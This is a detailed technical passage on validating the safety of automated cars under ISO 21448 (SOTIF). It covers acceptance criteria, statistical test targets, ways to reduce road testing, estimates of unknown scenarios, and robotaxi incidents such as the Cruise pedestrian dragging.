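Putze and colleagues illustrate the model with an automated car following a truck in winter. Plates of ice on the truck may fall off. The car's sensors have only a limited view of the load on the vehicle in front, and the manoeuvre specified for avoiding a falling load is inadequate.

The ice on the truck activates the weakness in the sensors. The car does not register the ice, so it keeps its usual distance. Failing to drop back is the hazardous behaviour, and Putze and colleagues stress that many hazardous behaviours are omissions like this. The hazardous event occurs when the ice starts to fall, and the passengers may be injured if it hits the car. Putze and colleagues do not treat the collision as the hazard, because engineers would then be more likely to overlook measures that can still prevent it, such as emergency braking.

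The weakness in the manoeuvre matters once the ice is falling. Swerving may protect the passengers, but it could endanger a vehicle in the next lane, roll the car over or send it into oncoming traffic. The falling ice is a triggering condition for the dangerous swerve. With the short following distance, the hazard already exists, and the falling ice is the condition under which it can cause harm.

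Putze and colleagues take the example only as far as the causes, but it can also illustrate the four areas. Suppose nobody on the development team has thought about ice on trucks, so the scenario is in area 3. On a test drive, a plate of ice lands just in front of the car and the safety driver takes over. The engineers study the recording and add the scenario to their list, which moves it to area 2. The car is no safer yet, but the team can now work on the problem.

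The behaviour stays under review after the initial screen, since falling ice can injure people and drivers cannot always avoid it. The engineers identify both weaknesses and change the design. Because the car cannot see the truck's roof, they make it keep a four-second gap instead of a two-second one behind all trucks in freezing weather. At 50 miles an hour, this increases the gap from about 45 metres to about 90. They also let the car swerve only if the next lane is clear, and otherwise make it brake.

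These changes require another hazard analysis. Other drivers may pull into the longer gap, and hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. The engineers adjust the design again, then test it in simulation and on a track, varying the speed, the size of the ice and the surrounding traffic.

If the car consistently responds safely when it has had time to drop back, the engineers can move those cases to area 1. If it still responds badly when an ice-covered truck pulls out just in front of it, those cases stay in area 2, and the engineers must show that they are rare or mild enough to meet the acceptance criterion. The engineers have now split one entry on the list into several. Ice falling from a bridge may still be in area 3.

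### How the sorting goes wrong

A scenario can be known to one team and unknown to another. A camera supplier may have seen its product misread signs in low sun without telling the car maker's braking team. If the car maker counts the scenario as known because the supplier knows about it, perhaps nobody will test how the car responds. The scenario belongs in area 2 only once the people responsible for the whole vehicle have listed it.

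Broad categories can also hide dangerous cases. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi following a long bus with a joint in the middle. The robotaxi's software tracked the front half and ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back of the bus. A developer that had tested only rigid buses might have listed "following a bus" as known and safe.

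The same problem arises when a category covers a range of measurements. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives the example of a car travelling through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Whole-number speeds alone give 205 combinations, and ten kinds of lighting raise the total to 2,050. A car could pass at every speed the team tries and fail at one in between. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and found that the methods concentrated on moving road users. Developers who rely on these methods may therefore categorise traffic finely but road layout and weather too coarsely.

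Some scenarios are hard to classify because the operational design domain has unclear limits. Zhang and colleagues treat another driver's misbehaviour as part of the domain if the car should be able to tolerate it, and otherwise as an exit from the domain. They know of no method for defining a domain completely, so a developer could make its record look better by declaring awkward cases out of scope. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must recognise when it is leaving its domain and respond safely, since it has no driver to do so.

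Safety measures can create hazards of their own. In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally a sensible response to a crash, and dragged the person underneath it. The operator tried to present the event as an unforeseeable freak accident, but Koopman and Widen reject that excuse because the car moved without establishing where the injured person was.

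Stopping can cause problems too. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency services, although nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person. Some robotaxis had stopped to avoid a crash in a situation they could not handle. A test that counted only collisions would have recorded those stops as successes.

Finally, the size of an area in ISO's diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, which readers may mistake for a probability. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can hurt people. Suppose area 2 contains 100 scenarios, of which 90 each occur once per 100 million miles and ten each occur once per 100,000 miles. If the developer fixes the 90 rarer ones, area 2 shrinks by 90%, but the rate at which the car meets its unsafe scenarios falls only from 100.9 to 100 per million miles,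 or by less than 1%.

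## Turning an acceptable rate of harm into a test target

Engineers working through unsafe scenarios need a limit to know when the remaining risk is low enough. ISO calls this limit an acceptance criterion and defines it as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". For one hazard, needless braking, the taxi company might accept at most one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving. It then needs a validation target, which is the test result it will accept as showing that it meets the criterion. Under the zero-failure bound, the target would be 300 million hours without such an injury. No company can drive that long before release, so the taxi company has to find an equivalent target that a test can reach.

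A criterion can limit the severity of unwanted behavior instead of its rate. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers when it should not. Engineers can compare the effect with that of a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle, and limit the system's steering accordingly. This does not limit how often the system steers wrongly, so it cannot support a rate claim by itself.

### Four ways to justify a limit

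ISO names four rationales for setting the limit and permits others. Each needs a different benchmark.

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good") compares a new system with existing ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a stricter version, which requires the new system to exceed its predecessors in safety and performance. The benchmark is the record of a comparable system or the criteria its developer had to meet. A manufacturer replacing an emergency braking system has such a benchmark, but the first company to run driverless taxis had none.

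A positive risk balance means the automated vehicle causes fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. To show this, the developer needs crash statistics for human drivers and an analysis of how much risk the system removes. National averages may set too low a standard, because they include old cars without modern safety equipment.

The principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until further measures would be unreasonable. The benchmark therefore depends on which further measures are feasible. If a cheap second sensor would halve the rate of needless braking, the developer should fit it even if its cars already do better than human drivers. Zhang and colleagues propose using ALARP to decide when to stop searching for dangerous scenarios and redesigning the car. They caution that this requires an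 estimate of the remaining risk, and that data on human driving may not reflect the situations automated cars get into.

Minimal endogenous mortality starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to it. Suppose that the lowest rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and that the taxis may add a twentieth of this, or 1 per 100,000. The limit is then one death per 20 million hours for someone who rides 200 hours a year, and one per 40 million for someone who rides twice as much.

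Putze et al. (2023) observed in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO permits qualitative criteria but names only quantitative rationales. Unlike ISO, civil aviation guidance sets numerical limits by severity, and according to Putze et al., it allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview, describes a proposed fifth rationale called "effectively no fleet incidents". Its proponents argue that the other four are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical car systems. The number of injuries a limit permits grows with the size of the fleet. If a manufacturer sells a million cars and each is driven 300 hours a year, a limit of one serious injury per 100 million hours permits three a year.

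In an example from ISO's annexes, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, since the system should not cause more of these collisions than it could prevent. To find the benchmark, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions, the average is one per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two makes the limit one needless braking per 4 million kilometres. Showing that a system meets this limit at 95% confidence takes about 12 million kilometres without a needless braking.

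This comparison is strict in that most needless braking does not cause a collision. But emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, which makes the comparison more lenient, and Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for this leniency.

### From injuries to needless braking

Annex C.2 of the standard contains a way to avoid treating every needless braking as a collision. It divides the path from the behaviour to the injury into steps:

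A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that, when the behaviour occurs, the car is in a situation where that behaviour could cause harm. P(C|E) is the probability that the people involved then fail to keep control, and P(S|C) is the probability that the result reaches the given severity.

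For needless braking, suppose that another car is close behind 10% of the time, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and that 10% of the collisions seriously injure someone. One needless braking in 1,000 then causes a serious injury. If the company accepts one such injury per 100 million hours, it can accept this much needless braking:

R_HB = (1 / 100,000,000) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 1 / 100,000 per hour

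At 95% confidence, the validation target falls from 300 million hours without a serious injury to 300,000 hours without needless braking. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about four months instead of more than 340 years.

Needless braking now counts as a test failure, whether or not it hurts anyone. A car that brakes needlessly once per 50,000 hours has only a 0.25% chance of completing the test without a failure, even though 999 in 1,000 of those brakings would cause no serious injury.

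### Faults in the formula

Putze and colleagues found three faults in the Annex C.2 example. First, some of its probabilities omit necessary conditions. The calculation uses P(S|C), the probability of a serious injury after any loss of control, but it needs P(S|C,E,HB), the probability after a loss of control that follows needless braking with another car close behind. Suppose 10% of all rear-end collisions cause serious injuries, but many of those collisions happen in slow traffic. If the system brakes needlessly mainly on highways, the correct figure might be 30%, and the true injury rate would be three times the calculated one.

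The formula also treats a single hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. Risks from several behaviours add up, as they do for the minor behaviours that the initial screen removes, so a company with ten behaviours might give each a tenth of the acceptable rate of harm. With the same three probabilities, the company would then need 3 million test hours without a failure for each behaviour, though one test could cover all ten.

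Counting the behaviours together requires fewer test hours. If one in 1,000 instances of each behaviour leads to a serious injury, 300,000 hours without any of the ten behaviours is enough to support the original limit. If the proportions differ, the company can use the highest proportion for all ten.

Finally, the example takes the probabilities as "known from field data", but they depend on the driving system, which influences the situations it gets into. Putze and colleagues point out that a car restricted to traffic jams is more likely to have a truck in front of it, and even a preference for highway routes changes the probability. A figure from human drivers could therefore be wrong for an automated car. The developer has to validate each probability for its own system or explain why it need not.

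The same difficulty affects a method from De Gelder and colleagues (2021), who calculated risk from exposure, severity and controllability. In their case study, they took exposure from experienced human drivers following a set route and used simulations for severity and controllability. Putze and colleagues otherwise used this method as a model, but they object that exposure cannot be independent of the driving system.

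### Adding up the ways to cause one injury

To correct the formula, Putze and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability of a harm H. They consider every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that could lead to it:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

For each combination, the developer multiplies the probability of the trigger, the probability of the behaviour given the trigger, the probability of the event given both, and the probability of harm given all three. The sum of these products over all combinations is the upper bound. To bound serious injuries alone, the developer multiplies each term by the probability that the harm is serious, given everything that led to it.

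The earlier example of ice on a truck has two such combinations. The car may follow too closely, or it may try to swerve around falling ice when a vehicle in the next lane blocks its way. In either case the ice may hit the car and injure a passenger. The numbers here are invented.

| Path to injury | Trigger, per hour | Behaviour, given the trigger | Event, given both | Injury, given all three | Injuries per hour |
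|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | Icy truck ahead: 1 in 100 | Fails to drop back: 1 in 10 | Ice falls: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Unsuitable swerve | Ice falls from truck ahead: 1 in 100,000 | Starts to swerve: 1 in 10 | Next lane blocked: 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 million |

Each path on its own meets a limit of one injury per 100 million hours, but together they can cause one per 67 million hours. A company that analysed them separately would approve a car whose injury rate is about 50% above the limit.

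The sum is an upper bound because the paths can overlap. If a car follows too closely and also starts an unsuitable swerve, the same injury counts in both rows. Developers can subtract the overlaps to get a more accurate figure, but they must then estimate more probabilities.

Putze and colleagues assume that the harm occurs only through combinations the developer has identified. If the harm can also occur through a third path nobody has thought of, its true probability can exceed the bound.

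### Separating the trigger from the response

The company can shorten the test further by dividing the hazardous behaviour itself into two parts. ISO's annexes contain an example in which a car detects an object too late or not at all. This can only happen if there is an object to detect, so the expected rate of the behaviour is:

E[HB] = E[Trigger] × P(HB|Trigger)

E[Trigger] is how often the car encounters an object, and P(HB|Trigger) is the probability that the car then fails to detect the object in time. The company can estimate the two separately, by different methods.

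Suppose the company must show that its cars miss an object in their path at most once per 100,000 hours. In 10,000 hours of recorded driving, the cars encountered 80 such objects, so with 97.5% confidence the true encounter rate is below one per 100 hours. At that rate, the cars meet the target if they miss at most one object in 1,000. About 3,700 staged encounters on a test track without a miss would show this, again with 97.5% confidence.

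Each estimate has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, so the chance that at least one is wrong that way is at most 5%, even if the two errors are related. In general, if the error probabilities are α₁ and α₂, the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). The company can claim 95% confidence after 10,000 hours on the road and 3,700 staged encounters, instead of 300,000 hours on the road.

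The saving depends on staging the encounters. At the observed rate of one per 125 hours, waiting for 3,700 objects to appear on the road would take about 460,000 hours, longer than the original test. The staged objects must also be as hard to detect as the ones on real roads, because the company would learn little about detecting dark tyres at night from tests with bright foam blocks at noon.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for a car's perception system, accounts for varied conditions by dividing drives into categories that do not overlap, so nothing counts twice. One category covers all drives without any special condition. The overall misperception rate is the sum of each category's misperception rate multiplied by how often that category occurs. The method works only if the categories cover the external conditions that trigger dangerous errors. The developer must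 also account for conditions that tend to occur together, such as slippery roads and poor visibility from rain or snow.

Engineers can estimate how often triggers occur from crash statistics, weather records and road maintenance reports. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), they will have to look at such data in a completely new way, and dependencies between the triggers are a further challenge.

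Betschinske and colleagues describe an application to emergency braking in which the trigger is an internal error: the system falsely predicts that the car is about to collide. Only some false predictions make the car brake. If false predictions are much more frequent than needless braking, the developer can estimate their rate sooner. In simulations, however, estimating how often a false prediction leads to braking required more data. Recordings from an older system could supply the data, but only if the developer can show that the new software produces the same distribution of false predictions on the old recordings as on new ones.

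### Ten ways to reduce field testing

Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce the amount of road driving needed to demonstrate an acceptable risk. They judged ten approaches on four criteria: whether engineers can calculate the reduction, how valid the result remains, whether the method is ready to use, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. The table replaces their symbols with words. "Varies" means the rating ranges from poor to good depending on how the developer applies the method.

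| Approach | Calculable saving | Validity | Readiness | Works without internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a limit on behaviour from a limit on harm | Good | Fair to good | Good | Good |
| Separating trigger and response | Good | Fair to good | Fair to good | Varies |
| Relying on redundant components | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Lowering the required certainty | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
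| Sequential testing | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Varies | Varies | Good |
| Choosing demanding routes | Varies | Poor | Poor | Fair to good |
| Extreme value analysis | Good | Varies | Fair | Varies |
| Replaying recorded drives | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Testing selected scenarios | Fair to good | Fair | Fair | Varies |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they call them subjective. The car-parts company Continental funded the work.

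Redundancy makes testing easier when a car has two independent ways of doing the same task and needs only one to work. If each fails in one encounter in 1,000, both fail together in one in a million, and the developer can test each against the one-in-1,000 limit. This calculation assumes independent failures, so engineers have to rule out shared weaknesses or model them. Betschinske and colleagues add that a complete second channel for something as complex as emergency braking usually costs too much.

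Lowering the required confidence is the simplest way to shorten a test. ISO's example uses 67% confidence, and the standard sets no minimum. For the needless-braking limit, 67% confidence requires about 111,000 hours without a failure, compared with 300,000 at 95% and 460,000 at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that recommends lowering the confidence to save testing, and they warn that doing so without good justification could look like negligence.

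Sequential testing means checking the results as they arrive, under rules fixed in advance for when to pass the system, reject it or continue. The developer can then keep driving after a failure, unlike in an ordinary test. But the method rarely shortens a test in which no failures occur. To need less driving than the zero-failure test at 99% confidence, the developer would have to accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

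A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs the same 300,000 hours to reach 95% confidence. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the figure to about 192,000 hours without any more evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge or data from earlier systems into a prior.

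Test drivers can encounter more failures by choosing difficult roads, but engineers then have to weight the results to reflect normal driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test with results weighted this way. It is safer to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive. Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often more serious events will happen.

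Developers already commonly replay recorded drives through new software, which can avoid a new road test after each software change. Hardware changes are harder to handle because a new camera, or the same camera in a different position, would have recorded something else. In 2021, a company announced a system for converting old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no detailed public account of how it works.

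Researchers widely support testing selected scenarios, but passing 1,000 scenarios does not correspond to any particular number of miles. Engineers need to know how often each scenario occurs and how much of normal driving the full set covers. The researchers found no specific thresholds for sufficient coverage.

Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the approaches can fully replace field testing. Developers can combine several of them, but no approach is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Standards writers may therefore settle on a figure by convention. A 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that level 3 cars need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. For a higher level of automation, a target derived from an acceptable risk would require an infeasible test distance.

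### Checking a derived target

A reviewer should first check the units of the acceptance criterion. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria come in several forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general positive balance, which makes them hard to compare with a system's remaining risk. A limit of one death a year across a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night equals one death per 876,000 driving hours. If the fleet grows to 1,000 cars, the same yearly limit becomes ten times stricter per hour, and the old test target is no longer enough.

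The benchmark must also match the planned conditions of use. The reviewer should ask whether the company chose the benchmark before it saw the test results, because different rationales can produce very different limits.

Next, the reviewer should trace every probability to its source and recalculate the target with less favourable values. Suppose the company estimated each of the three 10% probabilities in the needless-braking example from 10 cases in 100. At 95% confidence, each true probability could be as high as 16.4%. Using 16.4% for all three raises the target from 300,000 hours to about 1.3 million. The three estimates and the road test still each have a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 80%.

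The reviewer should also add up the shares of the acceptable risk that the company assigned to each hazardous behaviour, including the behaviours it screened out as minor. The total must not exceed the acceptance criterion.

Lastly, the behaviour must be defined the same way throughout the calculation. Suppose the company estimates the probability of injury from all needless braking, including light touches of the brakes, but counts only emergency stops as failures in the road test. The light touches lower that estimate and so raise the acceptable rate, but the test then applies the higher rate to emergency stops, which are much more likely to injure someone.

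## Allowing for unsafe scenarios that nobody has found

The upper bound that Putze and colleagues calculate covers only the paths to injury that a developer has identified. Clause 11 of ISO 21448, as quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues, requires the developer to demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The developer's tests, taken together, must also represent the range of possible scenarios.

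Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, but a developer can measure how often a car fails even without knowing the causes. Suppose the taxi company completes its 300,000 hours of representative driving without any needless braking. Reflective banners on bridges will have appeared about as often in those hours as in normal service, even if no engineer has considered them. The limit of one needless braking per 100,000 hours therefore covers both known and unknown triggers.

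In the standard, Birkemeyer and colleagues counted 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but found no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. The main methods differ in what they assume about scenarios that testers have not seen.

### Driving, searching and simulating

Long test driving requires no theory about what causes failures, but it must include the same mix of conditions as normal service. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even unlimited data may not give full coverage if the company collects it badly. If a fleet returns to its depot whenever a storm approaches, extra years of driving will not reveal how the cars handle flooded streets.

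When testers seek out difficult conditions to find failures sooner, they can weight the results by a method called importance sampling. It multiplies each result by how common its conditions are in normal driving, divided by how common they were in the test. Suppose that rainy nights make up 1% of normal driving but 20% of a 10,000-hour test. The cars fail ten times in the 2,000 hours of rainy nights and twice in the other 8,000 hours. The unadjusted rate is 12 failures per 10,000 hours, but the weighted rate is about 3:

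10 × (1% / 20%) + 2 × (99% / 80%) ≈ 3.0

More than 80% of the weighted figure comes from the two failures in ordinary conditions. The engineers have learned a lot about rain, but they have less evidence about everything else than they would have from 10,000 hours of normal driving. Deliberate search works best when testers already know which conditions are difficult, and they often do not know this for unknown scenarios.

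Simulation allows far more attempts than real driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) estimated the probability of an accident in a highway scenario by steering the simulation towards dangerous situations and then weighting the results to correct for this. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than sampling simulated traffic at random. Compared with real driving, it was 10 to 300 times faster per processor, so 100 processors would make it 1,000 to 30,000 times faster. The estimate assumes that the model of normal traffic is right. A hazard missing from that model, such as an ice-covered truck, will not appear in the simulation, however many times it is run.

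Developers also have to choose which values to simulate, such as speeds or distances. They commonly assume that a car's behaviour changes smoothly between the values they try, but Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers have shown this is not generally true.

### What scenario generators leave out

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles, selected from 892 search results, to find out whether automated methods for generating scenarios could meet the standard's requirements. They found that no existing technique generated scenarios that both covered the car's whole domain and provoked hazardous behaviour.

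Some scenario generators use optimisation to search for the most dangerous case, but they can get stuck on variations of a single weakness. Others combine roads, weather and traffic systematically, which explores more possibilities but does not target dangerous ones. Generators based on recorded drives produce realistic scenarios but depend heavily on what the recordings contain. Experts can add missing elements by hand, but not to millions of scenarios.

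No automated generator covered everything a car would probably meet on real roads, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. Birkemeyer and colleagues thought it possible to cover a limited domain and recommended combining the techniques. They had no measurable definition of a hazardous scenario, so their classification involved some judgement. They relied on expert knowledge and counted a scenario as hazardous if it explicitly included a potential trigger such as a near miss.

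Language models may help make the scenarios more varied. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one on a laptop to write scenarios from a description of an autonomous system, its requirements and its surroundings. A second model criticises each scenario before a simulator runs it. The first model then uses the results to write variations on the scenarios that exposed problems, or to write a new kind of scenario. Hodge and colleagues report that this method found more hazards than the others they tested.

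Such a generator can move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. As with any set of selected scenarios, engineers still need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road to calculate a failure rate.

### Extrapolating from near misses

In extreme value analysis, engineers choose a measure of how close the car came to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the closest cases, and extend it to the point of impact.

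For example, the measure could be the time left before a collision if nobody reacts. Suppose that in 100,000 hours, the taxis come within 0.8 seconds of a collision 100 times, within 0.6 seconds ten times and within 0.4 seconds once. The count falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by 0.2 seconds. If this pattern continues down to zero seconds, the taxis will have one collision per 10 million hours. A zero-failure test would need 30 million hours to support that rate, 300 times as much driving.

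A small change in the pattern can change the estimate greatly. If the count falls only fivefold with each step below 0.6 seconds, the estimate becomes one collision per 1.25 million hours, eight times the earlier rate. The company would then expect two near misses within 0.4 seconds instead of one, but it would still have a 41% chance of seeing one or none, so the test could easily fail to distinguish the two patterns.

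Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and others that applied this method to recordings of ordinary driving. The estimated collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and estimating them took much less driving than a conventional test. However, the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness and on choices in fitting the distribution. Other researchers have proposed applying the method to needless emergency braking, using the system's internal data to measure how close it came to braking.

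The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes slightly too late. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may drive normally until it hits someone, so the near misses from its ordinary driving would not reveal the problem.

### The chance of meeting something new

Testers can also estimate how much their sample has missed, using a general statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. ISO 21448 does not require this method.

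Suppose the taxi company records 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, such as a cyclist overtaking on the right. Forty types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is the number of types seen once, f₁, divided by the number of encounters, n:

P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

We can see why by picking one of the 10,000 encounters at random and treating it as the most recent. Its type would have been new only if it appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 40 encounters.

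The result is an estimate with no stated confidence. If every type had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, although something new could still turn up the next day. The method assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so a record from Phoenix is a poor guide to how often cars will meet something new in Boston.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes a similar use in computer security. A tester who runs a program on many generated inputs can estimate the probability that an attacker will find a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate holds only if the attacker's tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

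The answer also depends on how finely the company defines its types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number of observed types to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The number of recordings stayed the same, so each type had fewer examples on average.

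Pal and colleagues also extend the idea from missing types to types with too few examples. When they divided their sensor data into still finer types, about 95% of it fell into types with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code. They calculated both figures from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any type missing from the sample, so the figures measure only how thinly the observed types were covered.

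Car developers face the same choice of how finely to divide their data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare "case" can mean anything from a driving situation to a combination of pixels. Familiar objects can also form an unfamiliar situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian holding the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. A car should stop and then continue at the first sign, but wait at the second until the worker turns it around. A company that counts only objects would consider both situations familiar once its cars had encountered people, poles and stop signs.

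### Why newness is not harm

A 0.4% chance of meeting something new is not a 0.4% chance of an injury. Many new types belong in area 4, the unknown but safe scenarios. To get from newness to harm, the company needs two more probabilities:

P(harm from a new type) = P(new) × P(hazardous behaviour | new) × P(harm | hazardous behaviour, new)

Suppose that one new encounter in 100 causes hazardous behaviour and that one in 1,000 of those cases injures someone. The risk is then one injury per 25 million encounters. If half of new encounters cause hazardous behaviour, the risk rises to one injury per 500,000. The count of 40 types is the same in both calculations, so it cannot show which assumption is right. It also gives no information about injuries from familiar types.

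The company can get a more useful estimate by examining the 40 encounters. If three of them made the car behave hazardously, using 3 instead of 40 in the formula gives an estimated 0.03% chance that the next encounter is both new and hazardous. Pal and colleagues propose a more general version that weights each type by how serious its consequences are. These estimates are less certain because they rest on fewer cases, and somebody has to judge each case correctly.

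### When surprises are rare but numerous

A developer who finds an unsafe scenario will normally fix it. This should make the car safer, but how much safer depends on how many unsafe scenarios remain. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. Both complete a billion miles of testing, and their developers fix every problem they find. The table adds figures to his example.

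| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types found in a billion miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Times each of those types appears | About 10 | Nearly always once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | More than 20 billion | 1.01 million |

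The first car becomes extremely safe, but the second improves by only 1%, even after its developers fix about 1,000 problems. Halving the second car's rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles. It faces what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very rare events are so numerous that together they make up much of the total.

The Good–Turing estimate can help a developer tell these situations apart. The second car meets about 990 types of surprise exactly once in a billion miles. This gives an estimate of 0.99 new surprises per million miles, which matches the rate that remains after the fixes. The first car will probably meet no type exactly once, so its estimate will be close to zero. The comparison assumes that engineers recognise every surprise and sort them into types correctly.

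*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to the SOTIF process. Its example is a company that simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of recorded driving, then checks the simulation with 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If many such hazards exist, the car will meet one of them much more often than once per 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios before release might cost more than any developer can afford.

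One proposal is to release a car when the available evidence gives a reasonable expectation that it is safe, then use early warnings from the road to reduce the uncertainty. This is more practical than waiting for billions of test miles, but it exposes the public to the car while its developer is still finding out how safe it is. The proposal therefore requires the developer to act on near misses before anyone is hurt, and not to set low standards at release on the promise of later fixes.

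The heavy-tail argument weakens when many surprises share a cause. If the second car's 100,000 types come from 100 underlying weaknesses, each responsible for 1,000 types, fixing a weakness removes all of its types at once, and the car's prospects are the same as the first car's. Koopman describes an early detection system that had trouble seeing people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had left out rain and construction zones. Training it on yellow clothing in general could have fixed many separate scenarios.

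A car may also respond safely to things it does not recognise. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends that cars detect surprises. If a car detected 90% of its surprises and handled them safely, for example by slowing down or asking for help, its rate of unsafe surprises would fall tenfold without anyone having to identify the types in advance. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants for this purpose. Koopman considers them essential to current services but warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not ask for help.

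Finally, the total risk may already be acceptable. The argument is about how quickly fixes reduce risk and does not show that the risk is high. If only one unsafe surprise in 1,000 injures anyone, the second car causes one injury per billion miles, far below the human rate.

Whether real roads resemble the second car's situation is an empirical question. In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. He now expects the tail to be heavy and doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He adds that they only have to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman and Widen also accept that technical measures might make a car acceptably safe despite a heavy tail, but they argue that developers cannot ignore the chance that substantial risk will remain after release.

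### Two failures that deployment exposed

Koopman and Widen's example is a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian after a crash in October 2023. The danger came from the combination of hitting a pedestrian and then pulling over. A developer could test the two separately, pass both tests and list both as known and safe. A simulation that stopped at impact would miss the dragging.

A remote assistant might not prevent such an injury either. Koopman notes that an assistant who joins after an event may not know whether a person on the ground had been hit or had tripped, or whether something is under the tyres.

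One crash also gives little information about how often similar crashes will happen. If a fleet has one crash in a given number of miles, the 95% interval for the expected number over that distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The developer can fix the problem straight away, but cannot tell from the count whether the crash was a freak event or a kind that would typically happen several times over that distance.

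Waymo vehicles mishandled a much more familiar situation. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its stop sign is extended, but not when it is folded back. Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses that they should have stopped for, which led to a recall and to federal inquiries from late 2025. Koopman argues that a situation can be common on the road and still be an edge case for a car if its training data contains too few examples. The car must also interpret the context correctly, which here means recognizing whether the sign is extended.

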